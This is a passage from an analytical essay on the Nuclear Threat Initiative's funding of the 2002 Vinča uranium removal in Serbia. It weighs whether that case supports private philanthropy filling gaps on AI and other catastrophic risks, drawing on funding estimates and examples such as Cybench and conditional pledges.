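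The spent fuel left Vinča in 16 lorries early on 19 November 2010. It travelled by rail to the Slovenian port of Koper, by ship to Murmansk and by rail again to the Mayak reprocessing plant in the Urals, where it arrived on 22 December, according to SETimes' *Serbia gets rid of dangerous nuclear material*. The shipment weighed about 2.5 tonnes and included 13 kg of HEU, the last in Serbia. John Kelly, who managed the project for the IAEA, told the BBC that the fuel had lost so much radioactivity that a person could hold a piece in one hand. His account supports what an agency official had told Bleek years earlier, that the fuel would no longer deter a thief. The spent fuel was therefore a greater security risk than American priorities implied, and NTI's money helped to end that risk too. In NTI's *Statement by Sam Nunn on Removal of All Highly Enriched Uranium*, Nunn said that the government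 had asked the foundation to fill a gap, but he did not repeat the claim about legal authority.

Dismantling the reactor has taken much longer. The Serbian government decided on it in 2002, as Nuclear Engineering International recounts, and the IAEA later expected some of the work to start in 2009. The reactor was still there when a reporter visited the site in September 2024 for AFP's *Power struggle* (2024). The article calls it "decommissioned", apparently meaning only that it had shut down. In March 2025 Serbia's state nuclear company signed a memorandum with a Chinese institute that included decommissioning a heavy-water research reactor, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Serbia signs MoU on nuclear energy with China* (2025). RA is a reactor of that type, so the dismantling was probably still unfinished 23 years after the deal.

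### The $3 billion claim

NTI now claims that the Vinča project "catalyzed what became a $3 billion U.S. government effort to secure nuclear materials". The claim appears in *Turning Risk into Action*, an article partly about choosing stories that will move donors. In its tribute to Turner, NTI instead credits its own work over 25 years with catalysing a programme that has invested more than $3 billion and removed or eliminated over 200 bombs' worth of HEU and plutonium. This broader claim is easier to believe because it covers all of NTI's lobbying and other projects. Neither article breaks down the $3 billion.

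This programme is evidently the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which the Energy Department announced in May 2004. The initiative's task, according to NNSA's *GTRI* (2012), a fact sheet from the department's nuclear security agency, was to find and secure or remove dangerous nuclear and radiological material around the world as quickly as possible. It was meant to consolidate and expand existing efforts, some of which were older than NTI.

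Romania shows how much work on removals was already under way. In September 2003 a Russian aircraft took 14 kg of fresh HEU from Bucharest to Novosibirsk, the first such removal after Vinča. It grew out of the Tripartite Initiative, which began in 1999. Bleek recounts that the IAEA wrote to eligible countries in 2000 and that Romania and Bulgaria quickly showed interest. The US government also paid for Romania's main inducement, about $3.5 million of LEU for another of the country's reactors. An official said the government could justify the expense only as part of a package covering all the dangerous material in Romania. American negotiators had refused to discuss a package in Belgrade the year before. The cases differ, however, because the new fuel helped a reactor stop using HEU, while cleaning Vinča's pool had no such direct link to weapons.

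Vinča made later removals easier. It was the first of these operations to send uranium to Russia, and the Russian transport company that worked on it later worked in Romania. An official there attributed the smooth negotiations to lessons from earlier operations. A State Department official told Nuclear Engineering International in 2002 that Vinča set "an excellent precedent" for 24 similar reactors in 16 countries. The United States had completed one removal every four years since 1994. In 2003 it completed two, the second in Bulgaria in December. But these gains came from the whole operation, so NTI's share of the credit for them can be no larger than its share for the operation itself.

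The 2004 change in US law is better evidence that NTI's own role had an effect. In the August 2002 press release, Nunn asked Congress for more flexibility to fund "collateral matters" that were essential to securing weapons material. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told VOA that NTI's role was extremely important but "reflects poorly" on the government's commitment. In October 2004 Congress passed a provision championed by Senators Pete Domenici and Dianne Feinstein. *Acceleration of removal or security of fissile materials, radiological materials* (2004) lets the Energy Department help close and decommission sites that pose a proliferation risk, and work with non-governmental organisations. Its definition of fissile material includes used fuel that is no longer radioactive enough to prevent theft. These terms closely fit Vinča, and the provision was still in the US Code in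 August 2026.

Vinča may not have been the cause, despite the close fit. Bunn, who coined the term "global cleanout", was calling for a worldwide programme within a week of the flight, and Potter had been lobbying officials since at least the mid-1990s. The attacks of 11 September gave such advocates a stronger argument. Bleek also found that the official assurances of 2002 had made it harder to persuade Congress that the government needed new powers.

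NTI was therefore one of several causes, and Vinča gave all the advocates a good example. If NTI's part in Vinča accounted for even 1% of the programme's $3 billion, that would be $30 million, or six times the grant. But the 1% is a guess, and some of that public money might have been spent later anyway.

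## The argument from Vinča to private funding on AI and other catastrophic risks

### Who cites Vinča, and for what

The people behind the deal were the first to hold it up as a model. In NTI's August 2002 press release, Turner called it an example of how governments, the private sector and international organisations could find solutions together. Nunn said it showed the kind of work needed under the G8's new $20 billion, ten-year commitment to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But both men were praising the whole operation. Nunn also asked Congress for spending powers that would have made NTI's part unnecessary, so he hardly meant that private donors should make such payments regularly. Bleek called NTI's direct role remarkable and "unlikely to be repeated soon". By 2014 NTI had stopped making grants, though it still paid partner organisations under contract, according to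 Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Carl Robichaud on October 14, 2014* (2014).

NTI has since told the story to donors. *Turning Risk into Action*, the NTI article that makes the $3 billion claim, recommends Vinča as an example that helps people see the value of prevention. The same sentence mentions the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an organisation that NTI set up to prevent the misuse of biology with the help of AI, but NTI does not argue from one to the other.

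Others who speak to donors tend to cite a different nuclear example, the Nunn-Lugar programme (formally Cooperative Threat Reduction), which secured and dismantled Soviet weapons after 1991. NTI's own president, Joan Rohlfing, cited the research behind it rather than Vinča when she spoke to donors and researchers in London (*Remarks by Joan Rohlfing at Effective Altruism Global*, 2021). Robichaud, who made nuclear grants for the Carnegie Corporation, gave Open Philanthropy four examples of philanthropic success in the field, including Nunn-Lugar but not Vinča. *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season*, from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, suggests applying the funding strategy that led to Nunn-Lugar to research on nuclear deterrence.

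On AI, Founders Pledge writes that philanthropists "can and must step in" where governments and companies fall short. Tyler John, who manages a fund for AI safety, opens a guide for major donors by calling Cold War philanthropists "the glue that held the world together" and says that donors can play that part again (Longterm Wiki's *The Foundation Layer*). That is an appeal to Cold War philanthropy in general. No named author seems to have published an argument from Vinča itself to AI. Such an argument would need five premises:

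1. A definite act can greatly reduce a grave risk.
2. Public bodies want that act but cannot fund one item it needs in time.
3. A private funder can pay for the item, with those bodies' consent.
4. The payment does not weaken public responsibility or encourage others to demand more.
5. Some risks from AI have this shape.

If all five are true, funders should look for such cases and keep money ready for them.

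### A definite act

Vinča fits the first premise well. Once the aircraft had left, nobody could steal the fresh fuel from Belgrade. Few other nuclear dangers are so easy to remove. Rohlfing thinks catastrophe would most likely come from a leader launching weapons on bad information, and removing uranium would not prevent that. She also doubts that a nuclear terrorist attack would by itself disrupt civilisation, though it might set off a larger war.

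Even with weapons material, success is harder to define when the goal is larger than one site. The MacArthur Foundation, for decades one of the main private funders in this field, set out to eliminate the stockpiles altogether, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. Robichaud, speaking alongside Rohlfing in 2021, said the foundation had given itself ten years. Its evaluators found that the grants were having a significant effect but saw no clear path from them to the goal. Some countries were never going to give up their material. MacArthur then left the field, and Rohlfing said that by MacArthur's own analysis this would cut private funding of roughly $85 million a year by 45%.

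MacArthur's experience is a reason not to argue from Vinča alone. People remember Vinča because it worked, and NTI repeats the story because it appeals to donors. A funder deciding whether to copy it needs to know how often such grants fail, including cases where a donor pledged money and the deal still collapsed. Nobody appears to have compiled that record. The Wilson Center calls the evidence that foundations succeed in spreading their ideas "often fragmentary", and NTI admits that when prevention works, it is often hard to say what made the difference.

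### A gap that officials want filled

Donors have trouble checking a government's claim that it cannot pay. NTI had only a week to decide and relied on Cagan's disputed explanation. Officials who want private money also have a reason to say that public money is unavailable. A donor could insist on seeing the legal analysis first, but it might then lose the chance to act. It can reasonably go ahead on incomplete evidence, as NTI did, but it should then assume that its money probably made the deal faster or easier rather than possible.

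Consent is easier to establish. NTI dropped its own plan for Vinča when Cagan told it to stay away, and came back when she asked. Some proposals for AI leave out consent. *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) calls on donors to set up an international body at once, without waiting for governments to agree on one. It argues that technology moves faster than legislators can, and that companies can threaten to leave any country that regulates them. The institution would bring together governments that are writing incompatible rules and develop common standards.

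A body like that might be useful, but governments would be free to ignore it. At Vinča, NTI paid for one part of a deal that the United States and Yugoslavia both wanted. It could also hand the work to the IAEA, which was already equipped to manage it, whereas Harris and Deb's donors would have to build the organisation as well as fund it.

### Objections to paying

A week after the flight, Matthew Bunn wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the country could not afford "to force the government to go to the private sector for handouts". He wanted a single office with all the necessary powers and about $50 million a year, which he thought could eliminate the worst threats within a few years. He criticized the government and did not say that NTI should have refused. But if Cagan had been able to offer the $5 million herself, her colleagues could not have delayed the deal by arguing over whether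 to involve a foundation.

NTI's own rule against taking over a government's job reflects much the same view, and NTI left the flight to governments. But NTI still supplied the main inducement in a negotiation between states over weapons-usable uranium, and few activities are more clearly a government's job. The rule is loose enough that its effect depends on the judgment of the people applying it.

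Private money could also let governments neglect their duties. The record after Vinča is mixed. The 2004 change in the law and the later American money for the clean-up suggest that officials did not come to rely on NTI for such work. But the deal's success made it easier for them to assure Congress in 2002 that nothing needed to change.

Bleek worried that countries would ask for more in return for their nuclear material once they saw what the United States was willing to arrange. He thought American negotiators could limit these demands by using other parts of the US relationship with a country as leverage, as they did when they hinted that Yugoslavia's aid was at risk. William Potter answered that it is good to have countries eager to sell their nuclear material, and that a package worth a few million dollars is cheap compared with a nuclear attack or other ways of defending against one.

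Comparing Vinča with the next removal, from Romania in 2003, proves little, because neither deal was purely a payment for uranium. Romania's main inducement was worth about $3.5 million, less than half of the roughly $7.7 million in payments and pledges to Yugoslavia. Per kilogram of HEU, though, Romania's was worth more, about $250,000 compared with $160,000.

Potter's reply is persuasive for research reactors because they hold a limited stock of HEU, and a country that sells its stock cannot easily make more. The reply is much weaker where people can recreate the danger. If a donor paid an AI developer to abandon a hazardous project, the developer could start another, and a competitor could start one in the hope of being paid too.

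Another problem is donors' accountability. Three people on a telephone call committed NTI's $5 million, and no voter could remove them. A post on Interfluidity calls philanthropy by the very rich "a poisoned chalice" when the public relies on it for defence, diplomacy and the prevention of nuclear war. At Vinča, governments could refuse NTI's money and kept NTI out of the uranium contract, and the IAEA accounted for the spending. These checks applied to how NTI carried out the project, but Turner and his colleagues alone decided that it deserved the money more than other causes.

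The problem may be worse with AI, because much of the new money comes from the industry itself. Turner made his fortune in television and had no stake in the uranium. A donor whose wealth is in AI company shares might have to fund safeguards that lower their value. Grant-seekers face similar suspicions. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, 2025) that foundations ask how they can know she "won't pull an OpenAI", a reference to the company that began as a non-profit.

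### How AI differs from a store of uranium

Inspectors could count the pieces of fuel at Vinča, but an AI model is a file, and someone can copy it without removing the original. Harris and Deb point out that a company can block hackers who misuse a model running on its servers, but nobody can recall a model once the company has released it for download. People can run such a model in secret and remove its safeguards.

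An unreleased model is a closer match to the Vinča uranium, because the aim in both cases is to prevent theft. But the institute there had little use for its uranium, which is one reason Belgrade could be persuaded to give it up. A company's best model is its most valuable product, so outsiders can help guard it but cannot expect to take it away.

Some AI risks depend on physical things, such as chips, data centres and the laboratory equipment needed to turn a dangerous design into a pathogen. People can count these things and control access to them, so the comparison with Vinča works better here. Even so, the work would never be finished, because AI developers keep releasing more capable models, and safeguards that work on current models may fail on later ones. At Vinča, nobody was making new HEU, and one flight ended the danger from the fresh fuel.

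The governments involved are also further apart on AI. In 2002 Washington, Moscow and Belgrade all came to want the shipment, though for different reasons. In November 2024 a report to Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to build human-level AI, as Founders Pledge recounts in explaining one of its grants. Rivals can still make narrow agreements, and the United States and Russia were not close allies when they moved the uranium. But Cagan had a specific request that Moscow could accept without giving up anything it needed. Negotiators would have to find a similar request for AI, which a private donor cannot provide by paying.

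Private money would also have less influence in AI than it had at Vinča. NTI pledged $5 million, twice the cost of removing the uranium. That is one part in 100,000 of the $500 billion that the Stargate data-centre project announced for AI infrastructure. A small grant could still fill a gap, because it has to cover only the missing item, but a donor could not buy a large change in an AI company's plans for anything close to what Vinča cost.

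### Two grants that come near the pattern

Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported Percy Liang at Stanford University to create Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that measures how well an AI model can carry out cyberattacks. This is an example of what a gap-filling grant for AI might look like. By October 2025, Cybench had become a regular part of pre-release checks on new models, and Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists it among the tests that national AI safety institutes have adopted.

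Cybench matches several of the premises. It is a single, definite item, public bodies needed something like it, and a private funder got it made. Unlike in the Vinča case, no agreement depended on it. Coefficient Giving does not claim that a government asked for the test or was unable to pay for one, and the institutes might have written their own. A test also only measures a danger, and someone else must act on the result. Once models can solve every exercise, the test no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a more dangerous one.

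The second grant is further from the Vinča pattern. In December 2024 Founders Pledge began to develop a project with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, on the catastrophic risks of AI competition between the United States and China. It arranged $300,000 from a group of donors and its own fund. Founders Pledge believed that governments were losing interest in AI safety just as their armed forces were becoming more interested in AI, so the gap it was responding to was a lack of political will. NTI's money worked because the State Department already wanted the uranium moved. The Carnegie project has to help persuade governments to act, so it has more in common with NTI's lobbying than with its grant.

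Much other AI philanthropy is also preparatory. The Effective Institutions Project's Foundation Layer Fund, which Tyler John manages, supports work including technical research, defences against AI-enabled pandemics and the training of specialists. The work it supports that most resembles the Vinča removal is technology for checking that countries comply with AI treaties. If governments wanted such a treaty and lacked only a way to verify compliance, a donor who had already paid for the technology could make the treaty possible.

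### How much private money there is

Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to limiting climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. This implies between $450 million and $750 million for AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving was trying to recruit donors when it published the estimate, so it had a reason to stress how little others give. Harris and Deb counted just over $300 million from American private foundations for all AI programmes from 2018 to 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. The two figures cover different donors and purposes, so comparing them does not show how fast funding grew.

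Larger sums are on the way. In October 2025 ten foundations promised $500 million over five years to put human interests at the centre of AI's development (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025), an aim much broader than preventing catastrophes. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% share of OpenAI was worth about $220 billion in May 2026, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Ransohoff, *The third wave of American philanthropy*, 2026). If the OpenAI Foundation sold 1% of its stake at that price and spent the proceeds on AI safety, it would spend roughly three to five times what all donors gave in 2024. It has no obligation to do so, and the value of its stake could fall.

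With that much money available, opportunities like the one Cagan brought to NTI may be scarcer than funding. The gaps that donor advisers find are often ones left by other donors. Founders Pledge offers to fund work that the largest funders are too slow or too politically constrained to support. Coefficient Giving says it can usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next best ones open to Good Ventures, its main funder. It adds that the source of money matters in policy work, so a group working on European policy benefits from having European donors.

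### Research and conditional pledges

Two other kinds of private action in the nuclear field avoid some of these problems. The first is funding research, as foundations did before Nunn-Lugar. In 1991 Nunn and Representative Les Aspin failed to win support for spending defence money on securing Soviet weapons. Ashton Carter of Harvard then briefed Nunn and Lugar, and later a larger group, on a report about the Soviet arsenal that the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation had helped to fund. A few weeks after the first attempt, Congress passed a similar measure from the two senators. In *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), the historian Benjamin Soskis concludes that Nunn might have got a bill through without the arsenal report, but almost certainly not as fast. By 2009 the programme had eliminated 7,514 warheads. Because the foundations funded research and the government paid for the programme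 itself, nobody could accuse the foundations of replacing the government. Robichaud has compared this patient building of a field with AI safety, where researchers also have to start before they know the answer. However, a funder cannot know in advance whether anyone will use the research.

A conditional pledge puts pressure on governments more directly. In 2006 NTI offered the IAEA $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, towards a bank of low-enriched uranium. Countries that lost their usual supply of reactor fuel for political reasons could buy from the bank, so they would have less reason to build enrichment plants that could also make HEU. NTI would pay only if governments contributed another $100 million in money or uranium and the agency approved the plan. This answers much of Bunn's objection, because the private money could not replace public money. But the pledge was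 far slower to take effect, as the uranium reached the bank in Kazakhstan only in 2019, thirteen years after the offer, whereas NTI had given Cagan her answer in five days.
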